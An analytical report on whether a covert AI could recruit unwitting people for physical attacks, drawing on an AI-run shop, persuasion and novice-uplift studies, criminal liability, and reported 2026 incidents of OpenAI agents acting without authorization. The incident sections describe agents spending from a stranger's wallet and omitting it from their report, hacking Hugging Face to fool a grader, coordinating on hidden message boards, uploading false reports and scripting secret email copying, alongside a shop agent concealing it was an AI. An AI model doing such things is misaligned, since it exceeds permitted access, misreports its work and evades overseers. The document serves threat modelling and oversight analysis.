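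The largest class looks less alarming when its tasks are read individually. Seven of the twelve were calls to the library. Both researchers also marked as security-relevant an MCP client's request to have an item delivered to a named person in Barcelona at an exact time. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes the advertisement, in which the agent requested that someone hand its owner, David, a cold Pepsi. A more worrying task in the class was to find and approach a particular person in San Francisco.

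The jobs that involved standing in for someone else closely resemble the services that North Korean programmers buy. On this marketplace the client could advertise openly, and one such posting drew 72 applications. None of the six classes covers receiving, storing or forwarding goods, the services that an AI that cannot handle goods itself would need most. A request to collect a parcel looks harmless, so the researchers would have had no reason to mark it, and the absence of these services from the classes does not show that nobody would offer them.

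Mehta and Deshkumar also tested whether simple screening would catch the abuse. They wrote seven rules, based mainly on keywords, price and the number of workers wanted, and applied them to all 303 tasks. The rules flagged 52 tasks. By the researchers' own labels, 51 of these were abusive and the other was one of roughly 250 harmless tasks.

A real platform should expect worse results, because the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the tasks and then tested them on the same tasks. They also did not count flagged posts as false alarms if they were obvious spam or tests. They accept that a more careful client could get past the rules. Still, the result shows that the crudest abuse was easy to find and that the site was not looking for it. Requests for up to 100 new accounts with shared passwords stayed up for as long as the client wanted. The researchers want the site to tell workers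 which tasks come from software and to require a person's approval for risky ones.

### The shop that Luna runs

On RentAHuman it is often impossible to tell whether an AI or a person was in charge. This is clearer at Andon Market, because Andon Labs, the startup that set up the shop, put an AI called Luna in charge and publicises what Luna does. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the shop as backed by Anthropic.

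Much of the public information comes from Andon Labs, which benefits from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the startup. But journalists have visited the shop and met the staff, so the basic facts are not in doubt.

bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian account of Bloomberg's reporting, gives the fullest list of what the company provided and what it left to Luna. The table combines it with the reports from Axios and Fortune (2026).

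| Need | Who met it |
|---|---|
| Premises | Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and obtained the permits |
| Money | Andon Labs gave Luna a budget of $100,000 |
| Goods and prices | Luna |
| Finding staff | Luna advertised, interviewed and chose two full-time workers |
| Employing staff | Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay |
| Decorating | Luna found painters through the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review |
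| Daily work | The staff greet customers and restock shelves, and take instructions from Luna over Slack, a workplace chat service |

Luna could therefore do nearly all the work of finding and directing people, including hiring skilled tradesmen it never met. The painters are a better test than the shop staff because they apparently took the job based on phone calls and payment, while the staff had a company behind their contracts.

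Luna could not supply the lease, the starting money or a legal employer. North Korea's invented programmers lacked similar things, and in both cases people provided them. Andon Labs provided them for Luna openly and had an interest in the result, but a covert AI would have to find someone else. Similarly, Krook writes that an agent can pay workers on ordinary hiring sites only if a user has given it card details or a login.

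According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own launch post, Luna did not tell applicants it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them. When one applicant apologised for not being able to see its face because the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. A covert AI would have to lie at that point, and Luna's answer doesn't show how well it would have lied.

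### What went wrong, and who noticed

Luna made many ordinary mistakes. It ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few people for the weekend rush. It changed the schedule only after talking to the team. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* also reports large unnecessary orders. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done in the shop, monitored its staff and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. This entry in the OECD's incident database is an AI-generated summary, so its details need confirmation.

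Andon Labs later opened a café in Stockholm run by another agent, Mona, which had similar trouble. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When told that the staff could not cook them, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and the staff said the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

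These mistakes did little harm because the staff knew what the business was for. A barista who knows that the café sells sandwiches can see that canned tomatoes are no use. Someone told a false purpose can correct only the mistakes that would matter for that purpose. One of the Spiderweb drivers died trying to deal with a fault in a load he did not understand. An AI that makes as many practical errors as Luna and Mona did would need helpers who could catch them, and for anything involving weapons those helpers would have to know the real purpose.

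In August, newspapers reported that Luna had dismissed an employee. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) says the employee was fired for repeated lateness and calls this the first known case of an AI manager firing someone. But according to The Next Web's account, which is based on the conversation logs, people were involved in the decision. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it, so it gave the worker warnings and extra training without acting on the policy. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended letting the worker go, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

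For a covert AI, forgetting a rule for months is a more serious weakness than placing a bad order for candles. The attack in Russia took more than a year and a half to prepare, and the organisers had to remember what they had told each driver. If Luna's memory is typical, an AI running such an operation might contradict its own cover story. Petersson told KTVU that the company would replace the model as better ones appeared, so this weakness may not last.

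Luna also had trouble with suppliers and customers. Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice 13 days after opening, complains of vendors who stopped replying and tools that did not work, but claims that revenue was growing. The shop still lost about $13,000 in its first weeks. Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day in sales to break even, and the rent alone is about $250 a day. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Five months after the opening, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to SFGate's report of a visit, describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

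The losses are weak evidence about procurement, because a buyer with $100,000 to spend only needs to get the goods, not make a profit. Being easy to cheat would be a bigger problem. Andon Labs had earlier worked on a vending machine run by an AI, and Slashdot notes that the machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked the AI into giving away its whole stock. A dishonest courier or supplier could presumably try the same, and a covert AI could not sue.

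### Persuading people to do more than an errand

The workers on RentAHuman had signed up to do odd jobs, and Luna's applicants wanted work. A covert AI might also have to persuade people who weren't looking for work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well AI persuades. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants chatted by text with either an AI or a human and were not told which.

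Three of the experiments measured changes of opinion on British policy questions. AI systems beat ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers. They beat the debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, over three times the canvassers' effect.

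A recruiter needs a person to agree at all, and the AI's lead was smaller on that measure. The share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and more of the difference came from donors giving larger amounts. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the participants another £1 to divide and found no detectable effect of either the AI or the canvassers. A helper on a long project would have to stay persuaded for longer than that, though the recruiter could keep talking to him.

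In the opinion experiments, the AI replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. An AI pretending to be a person would need similar limits, because sending 300 words in under a second would give it away. It might then persuade only about as well as a coached champion debater, which would still make it a capable recruiter.

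The experiment provides very little evidence about recruiting for crime. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys. They risked at most £1, and the charity was legal and respected, so no one could go to prison for saying yes. Nobody has shown that an AI that raises 15 pence more than a canvasser can talk a law-abiding person into receiving stolen goods. Criminal recruiters may not need to persuade such people. The men who burned the Leyton warehouse responded to an offer of money, and a recruiter who contacts enough people may find someone who needs little convincing.

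Some evidence suggests that a chatbot can encourage a person who is already willing to act. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told an AI companion in December 2021 that he was an assassin and planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan wise and assured him he could do it. Police later arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. According to Krook, the judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason Chail acted. But the idea was Chail's, and the chatbot was agreeing with its user rather than pursuing an aim of its own.

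### Who is guilty when nobody knew

Krook's paper is mainly about what criminal law can do when an AI hires people who don't know they are taking part in a crime. English law has long covered human organisers who do this. Someone who commits a crime through a person who does not know what he is doing is guilty as if he had done it himself, and the person he used is an "innocent agent". Krook illustrates this with the case of a man called Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some of it and passed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child and did not convict his wife.

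The rule moves the blame from the person who acted to the person who planned. Krook argues that the rule fails when the planner is an AI, because the law treats an AI as property and does not recognise it as capable of a guilty mind. In his first example, which is close to the case of a covert AI, a user asks an agent to make money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme with hired helpers. The user did not intend the crime and the developer did not foresee it. If the helpers did not know about it, no one is guilty, which Krook calls a responsibility gap.

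He examines five such scenarios and asks in each whether the user, the AI, the developer and the hired worker would be liable. Of the 20 answers, he counts one clear yes, ten that depend on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and nine that are no. This count makes the liability gap look wider than it is, because five of the nine are for the AI itself, and imprisoning an AI would serve no purpose. Victims need at least one person to be liable in each scenario. The count also doesn't measure how often each scenario would occur.

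The best objection to Krook's argument comes from his own concessions. Workers who suspect a crime and avoid asking may be guilty through wilful ignorance. A developer who foresaw that its product might commit such crimes and took no precautions could be negligent. Foresight is therefore the central question, and the answer depends on the date. In 2021 a developer could plausibly have said that it never imagined an AI inventing people to deceive strangers. This would be much harder to say after August 2026, when AISI reported an AI doing exactly that. The worst crimes also tend to involve work that nobody can do innocently for long, such as assembling weapons.

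The objection narrows the gap, but existing law might still find no one guilty if a developer took reasonable care and each worker did something harmless. Krook would deal with this partly through strict liability, which applies without proof of intent or negligence. He would impose it on developers for risks to society as a whole, and on users and workers for risks that have become common knowledge. He rejects prosecuting the AI. Strict liability for workers might make people more careful about odd jobs from unknown clients, but it would also punish some people who had been thoroughly deceived.

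It is less clear how much the gap would help a covert AI, since its developer could switch it off without waiting for a court. Innocent helpers can also go to the police without confessing to a crime, although the Spiderweb drivers' long detention suggests that this is not a reliable safeguard. Krook expects similar pressure to hold workers responsible where the user is anonymous, since the worker may be the only person the police can identify. Workers who had heard of such a case might be slower to go to the police.

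### Open errands and secret work

For legal jobs that its owner knows about, an AI can now largely make up for its lack of a body by hiring people. Luna hired shop assistants and painters, and clients on RentAHuman could choose among dozens of applicants for a small errand. An AI with money could probably have found someone to collect a parcel before RentAHuman existed, because couriers and tradesmen have taken online bookings from strangers for years and rarely need to know whether the customer is a person.

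Andon Market also shows how an AI could get a delivery address. A shop has premises, an account with suppliers and staff who take in boxes every day, which is much of what the Islamic State's front company lacked. Luna could order goods in the shop's name, and employees might accept strange deliveries as another of the manager's mistakes. The Stockholm staff accepted the eggs and tomatoes, but they also put Mona's odder purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame", drawing attention that a covert AI would want to avoid.

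The owner would be an even greater obstacle. Andon Labs could reconstruct from Luna's conversations why a worker kept his job for months. An agent using the shop for another purpose would have to hide its messages from the owner or work through accounts the owner did not know about. It would then lose the lease, budget and legal employer that made Luna's hiring possible. It would also need money the owner did not know about, as the unauthorized agents of 2026 did.

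Neither case involved physical work that was both skilled and secret. Painters are skilled, but they could discuss the job with anyone, bring their own tools and leave when it was finished. Someone assembling and testing a weapon would need to be competent, keep quiet and put up with an AI manager that might lose track of earlier conversations. Spiderweb's organisers gave that work to two people they had vetted in person. Luna took several months, and a reminder from its owners, to deal with an employee who kept arriving late.

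## Expert advice carried out by inexperienced hands

Luna could hire experienced painters, but a covert AI might have to rely on whoever was willing and supply the expertise itself. Its design skill would then be useful only to the extent that a beginner could carry out its designs.

People who doubt that novices could carry out expert advice usually point to tacit knowledge, which is what a practitioner can do but cannot fully write down. A good baker can feel when dough has been kneaded enough, but a recipe can only describe that feeling.

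*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) gives some idea of how much depends on the person who receives the instructions. It compared experts and novices who received the same requests for help with a failed robot. Experts succeeded in 76.2 percent of their trials and novices in 47.9 percent. The gap was smallest when someone only had to retrieve an object and largest in hardware repair, where the experts' odds of success were almost 13 times the novices'. Some of that gap may come from knowing what parts are called and where to find them, which an AI could explain, rather than from manual skill.

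### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether AI advice can make up for inexperience comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks, which together stood in for the work of producing a virus. AI companies and governments worry that AI could help amateurs with such work.

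The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent), a difference small enough to be due to chance. But with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

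The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimates that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a modest harm, no effect and a more than doubled chance of success. The estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5 percent. The AI users also tended to get further before failing, and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of them than of the other novices completed the step.

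It is less clear that a lack of tacit knowledge held the novices back. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, which fits the idea that manual skills are easier to show than to describe. But the researchers had expected growing cells to be hard for this reason, and beginners did well at it, with about 55 percent succeeding without AI and 69 percent with it. AI helped participants less in a task that depended on analysis and choosing the right materials, because the models often gave wrong answers. AI users made their first requests for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, so the advice failed before the manual work began.

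Better models could fix that kind of failure, so the trial's most serious limit is the age of its models. Participants started with the models available in June 2025, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model released a year later.

Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a covert AI's helper. The researchers provided the laboratory and the materials, so the trial did not test procurement. Participants could repeat a failed task as often as they liked. They attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, which is more than an employer can count on from strangers hired online.

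The trial was harder in one respect, though, because the novices had to work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues suspect that many could not recognise a bad answer or think of the right follow-up question. Forty percent of the novices with AI never showed it a picture of their work. A covert AI would direct the job and could ask for a photograph after every step.

In *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026), an AI agent talked 20 people through a physical repair to a robot. Nineteen finished. They needed about 20 exchanges on average, when nine would have been enough. The repair followed a known sequence, and a lamp came on when it had worked. This is good evidence that an AI can direct a beginner through a problem somebody has already solved, but not that it could work out remotely why a new machine doesn't work.

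### Two teams and a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether AI helps people work with unfamiliar machinery. In August 2025 the company randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Each team had a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, first with the maker's controller and then with the team's own programs.

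The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On four programming tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other team 361. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed a false claim online, gave up on the easiest method, and needed a hint from the organisers. It wrote its control program faster, but the program was clumsier to use. The team with Claude got its arithmetic wrong and sent its robot towards the other team's table, where an organiser grabbed it and switched it off.

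Two teams on one day is a tiny sample, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Anthropic acknowledges that the result may exaggerate the benefit, because all eight volunteers used Claude every day and half of them suddenly had to work without it. The volunteers could also already program, which made them much better prepared than the novices in the laboratory, and nobody had to build or repair the robot.

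For a second *Project Fetch* report, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. It did the same four in an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds. The model from August 2025 had been unable to do the job without people, so the programmers had become largely redundant within a year.

A person still had to plug in the laptop, type the first instruction and approve commands. Opus 4.7 also failed to bring the ball back. It could position the robot behind the ball but could not adjust its pushes well enough when the ball rolled off course. People had managed this with a hand controller after some practice.

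This rapid progress is a reason to discount the laboratory result, but it may not carry over to manual work. A program that fails to connect to a robot returns an error message and can retry within seconds, whereas a badly made joint produces no message. An AI in another city would learn of the fault only if the person noticed and mentioned it.

### Watching through a camera

An AI that could watch a beginner work might notice the fault itself. If it could also correct each step, as a human teacher does, it would not need to write down the whole skill in advance. This is a good reply to the argument from tacit knowledge, and the best evidence for it comes from medicine.

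*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a study of eight nurses who had never used ultrasound. After a short course, they scanned the hearts of 240 patients, following software instructions on how to move the probe. Experts judged the scans good enough for three basic assessments in 98.8 percent of cases, but did not judge whether patients got the right diagnosis. In randomized trials cited in *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, live AI guidance also helped beginners scan faster or get better images.

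The evidence from surgery is more mixed. Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, combined three randomized trials with 281 medical students and found no significant difference in technical skill between students coached by AI and students taught by human experts, though one trial favoured the AI and another favoured the humans. In a further trial of 97 trainees, *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, those with AI feedback got better overall scores than those with a human teacher, but experts who did not know how each trainee had been taught rated the two groups about the same.

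Developers built each of these medical systems for one kind of task, and the surgical students practised on simulators. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) describes a system that was also built for one kind of task, cleanroom manufacturing. It monitors the work through mixed-reality goggles and flags settings that depart from a written procedure. A covert AI would be unlikely to find a ready-made system for coaching people to build a weapon. Without one, it would have to make its own coaching system or rely on its general abilities.

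General models are much worse at this. *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested them on videos of people cooking, exercising and handling equipment. The models were fairly good at giving the next instruction but worse at noticing mistakes. When a cook needed a warning not to put salsa on a pizza, one small model told him to start the microwave. The paper's figures imply that the best-balanced model, Gemini 3 Pro, missed about 35 percent of the moments that called for a response. The paper itself puts this at 22 percent, but that is a share of all the moments tested, including those when the model should have stayed silent.

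*FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) scored AI systems from 0 to 1 on giving correct, timely guidance without being asked. None of the five systems in the main comparison scored above 0.07, while human instructors scored above 0.88. Part of this gap comes from the test, which used the instructors' own remarks as the standard. When the researchers told Google's Gemini 3.8 Live exactly when to speak, its score on one set of recordings rose from 0.06 to 0.26, and to 0.35 when they also told it what the user had just done. Much of the difficulty was therefore in noticing when guidance was needed.

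A covert AI could partly get around this by having its helper stop and ask for a check after each step, since the systems were generally better at answering questions. That would be slow, but it might catch a misplaced part. It would not catch a mistake that leaves no visible mark, and it would come too late if the mistake had already injured someone.

### What this means for drones

A group that uses ready-made aircraft, as the Islamic State did with its quadcopters, avoids much of the building work, so better design would add little to a simple campaign.

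AI might be more useful as a pilot. In Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, Andon Labs tested 15 models on the software needed to fly a small drone through an office and find and follow a particular person. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat a reference program on four of the five component tasks in at least one attempt, but on only three on average across its attempts. When it controlled a real drone, it mistook a wall for a doorway and flew into the wall. The tests used slow flight in a single office, so they don't show how well a model would fly outdoors. A reliable AI pilot would still replace only the person at the controls.

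Design skill might matter more for an ambitious project, such as a larger or faster aircraft that no shop sells, but the helper would still have to build it. Nobody has measured whether the 1.4-fold gain from the laboratory also applies to building drones. If it did, it would raise a helper's chance of success from 50 to 70 percent on an easy job, but only from 5 to 7 percent on a hard one. An AI that understood its helper's limits would have good reason to avoid hard jobs, and would probably choose a shop-bought aircraft too.

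A shop-bought drone does not come with a weapon, however, so even a simple campaign includes one job where inexperience is dangerous. Unlike the laboratory novices, who could fail repeatedly and try again the next day, a beginner working with explosives might not survive his first mistake, and an accident could alert the police. It is hard to see how anyone could ethically test AI help with that work, so the size of the uplift there will probably remain a guess.

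## Unauthorized AI agents in 2026: money, numbers and late discovery

Someone has to pay for the aircraft, whoever builds it, and a covert AI has no salary or savings. It would also have to hide the work from its developer until it was finished. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in which its AI agents acted without authorization. One agent spent from a stranger's wallet, and hundreds of agents together attacked another company. These incidents are some of the best available evidence on whether payments would expose a covert AI, how much it would gain from acting in many copies, and how long it could go unnoticed.

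### What the agents were trying to do

The agents in these incidents were trying to finish a task or pass a test that OpenAI or an outside evaluator had set, and none is known to have sought a weapon. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had told them to score well at hacking and they decided to cheat, but they had not chosen a goal of their own. In June, an agent got into an Australian agency that holds data from Medicare, the country's public health scheme. It was looking up public spending on medicines, according to a British minister's speech summarised by Financiarul, a Romanian news site. The agents that invented supporters for their code in the UK test were also working on a set exercise, according to OpenAI.

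These agents therefore differ from a covert AI in that OpenAI knew what they were meant to achieve, and only the means were unauthorized. Few had a reason to plan for months of concealment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to break into other systems during the same test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT.

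But some of these attacks happened outside hacking tests. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, describes a study by Transluce, a non-profit research lab, which found that OpenAI agents doing ordinary searches for data attacked websites when they could not find what they wanted on the public pages. An agent that runs out of money halfway through a job faces a similar obstacle.

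### A payment in worthless tokens

On 26 June, an internal research model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family paid a transaction fee from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet. Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* explains that the model had to update a cryptocurrency trading program and install part of it on Sepolia, a practice network for Ethereum developers. Transactions on Sepolia cost a fee, and OpenAI had not given the model a wallet with any funds. The model tried to get free tokens and failed. It then checked 362 addresses until it found a wallet whose keys were publicly known, and used it to pay the fee.

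The tokens had no market value, so their owner, whom nobody has identified, lost practically nothing. OpenAI has not published how many the model spent, but it still classes the payment as unauthorized use of another party's wallet. The model's written reasoning addresses whether it had permission. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, quotes its conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned". The model did not mention the payment when it reported that the job was done.

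OpenAI found the incident on 25 September, 91 days later, in its own records of what the model had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task*, the company was reviewing the activity of older models at the time. No published account describes anyone tracing the tokens used in the payment.

This is weak evidence that a covert AI could spend money unnoticed, since nobody had a reason to trace worthless tokens. Someone who had lost $18,000, the cost of the largest known order by the Islamic State's buyers in Wales, would probably have complained. The incident also doesn't show that an AI can raise money, because the tokens couldn't buy anything. Transluce found signs that OpenAI agents had tried to break into a cryptocurrency exchange in September and trade there, but the attempts failed.

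### What records a payment leaves

A payment with real money leaves more evidence to trace. Most cryptocurrencies record payments on a public ledger, a permanent list that anyone can read, which shows the amount and time of each payment and the addresses of the wallets involved. In *Making deals with AIs*, researchers offered to spend money on an AI system's behalf and promised to use cryptocurrency where possible so that outsiders could verify the payments.

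A wallet address has no name attached, but a name usually becomes available when cryptocurrency is exchanged for ordinary money, because most large economies require the companies that do this, called exchanges, to check their customers' identities. A card issuer knows who holds the card and records the date, amount and seller for each purchase. A bank transfer has an account holder at each end.

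These records exist from the day of the payment, but they help little until somebody has a reason to look at them. Investigators pieced together the Islamic State's bank and PayPal payments only after the orders had gone through, and the US Treasury took more than a year and a half to sanction the Ankara company it accused of handling drone transactions for the group. Sanctions can freeze a company's money and deter others from dealing with it, but they cannot recover goods that have already crossed a border.

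A payment record also identifies an account, which may not belong to the person or program using it. The ledger entry from 26 June would have led an investigator to the wallet's owner, who had done nothing. The investigator would have needed other evidence, such as OpenAI's logs, to trace the entry to the AI. The agent on Sepolia bought nothing that needed delivering, so there was no delivery address to follow either.

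### Twelve hundred agents at once

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board in July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes most of the attack to copies of one internal model.

Investigators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent six days at OpenAI and took no fee. They were joined by a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine, and METR had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, though it says they are often unreliable. The counts are therefore approximate, but METR and OpenAI broadly agree about what happened.

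The incident is strong evidence that many copies of an AI can organise themselves. Nobody told the agents to work together, and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the rest. One agent took on the role of coordinator and, while active, gave out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. A covert AI placing many orders at once would need much the same ability.

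Although there were many agents, they shared a mistaken belief that the scoring program would check how they had reached their answers, and much of the attack was an attempt to find out how to fool it. OpenAI had never built that check into its version of the test. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, so they gained nothing from days of hacking. Copies of one model that read each other's messages are likely to make the same mistakes, and a thousand of them may be little better than one at catching an error. A covert AI that misjudged what makes a seller suspicious could repeat the misjudgement in every order.

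The agents were so active that on 4 July they overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services and took it down. This was a warning sign, but it looked like a technical fault. The security team opened an investigation the next day and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe an earlier message board. The team leaders did not understand what the agents had been using it for, and by 8 July the agents had a new one.

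Human conspirators also have to worry that someone who refuses to take part will inform on them. Some of OpenAI's agents did refuse, and a few took destructive action to stop others from moving private data. When one agent suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would mean manipulating a real person. OpenAI describes agents that quit the attack, but none that alerted staff. If that is typical, some copies of a covert AI could refuse to take part without exposing it, although a developer could presumably train models to report such things.

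The agents all ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so the company could stop the test runs and lock away the main model once it understood what was happening. But Transluce found signs of similar activity until at least 16 September, four weeks after OpenAI announced stricter controls.

### How long it took to find out

Outsiders exposed some of the incidents before OpenAI did. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents used a German-language coding wiki as a message board and made more than 15,000 edits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Researchers documented the edits, and OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in early September. The company said it had kept quiet because the incident resembled others it had already disclosed. Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees had known for weeks and said executives had pressed them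 to say nothing. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which is a narrower claim than denying that executives had.

The sources also disagree about how OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says its own monitoring flagged activity inside its network on 19 July, and that it connected this to Hugging Face the next day and told the company. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI claims it learned of the problem from Hugging Face. Either way, Hugging Face noticed the attack first, since it had announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.

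| What the agents did | When | When OpenAI knew | When the public knew | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to break into various websites, including a university library | At least March to 16 September | Not published | 23 September | Transluce |
| Used a German wiki as a message board | From mid-May | Weeks before the news broke, according to staff | Early September | Outside researchers; some OpenAI staff also knew |
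| Got into the Australian agency with Medicare data | June | By 10 September, when it told the government | 23 September | Not published |
| Paid from a stranger's wallet | 26 June | 25 September | 15 October | OpenAI, after widening its monitoring |
| Three other incidents, including the download of 24 years of hospital data | June | August or September for two of them | Mid-October | Apparently OpenAI |
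| Attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Tried to upload false reports while grading another model | 6 October | Not published | By 16 October | Apparently OpenAI |
| Wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly, but never ran them | A few weeks before 18 November | Not published | 18 November | Apparently OpenAI |

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports the email incident. OpenAI thinks the behaviour may be a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions, but is not sure.

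The later incidents in the table came to light faster, and part of the improvement may be real. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a procedure that OpenAI adopted in September for disclosing such cases. Cases ready for disclosure should become public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases can take longer. The procedure is voluntary (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*), and it doesn't speed up the discovery of an incident that no employee has spotted.

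Some of the improvement may also be an illusion, because recent cases can be public already only if somebody found them quickly. An October incident that takes three months to find will not appear in any table until January.

The list is also incomplete. OpenAI's disclosure page had 19 entries in mid-October, while Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as citing 80 known incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports his office's claim that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents at least 80 times. The two totals may count different things, and neither can include incidents that nobody has noticed. No court has tested the state's allegations, and OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

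### Detailed logs and few readers

This record can be read as evidence that an AI is very bad at hiding what it does and why. Three months after the wallet payment, OpenAI could still see what the model had done and how it had justified doing it. METR's investigators had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including their reasoning. Police who arrest a smuggler almost never get a written record of his thoughts. OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

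The other interpretation is that these records protected nobody while they sat unread. OpenAI was already using AI systems to monitor the reasoning of many of its models, but not in the tests that led to the attack. Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School told Scientific American he was surprised that the company had not previously been checking an agent's whole sequence of actions, as opposed to each step by itself.

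In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. That information did not reach the people who led the response to the July outage. In a complaint, the Attorney General accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing such signs, and OpenAI accepts that it should have acted earlier on some of them.

The second reading better fits the facts up to September. An actor that only needed to order something online and have it delivered could have finished well within the 91 days that the wallet payment went unnoticed. An AI preparing something as slow as Ukraine's truck-borne attack would have had to avoid a review of its logs for much longer.

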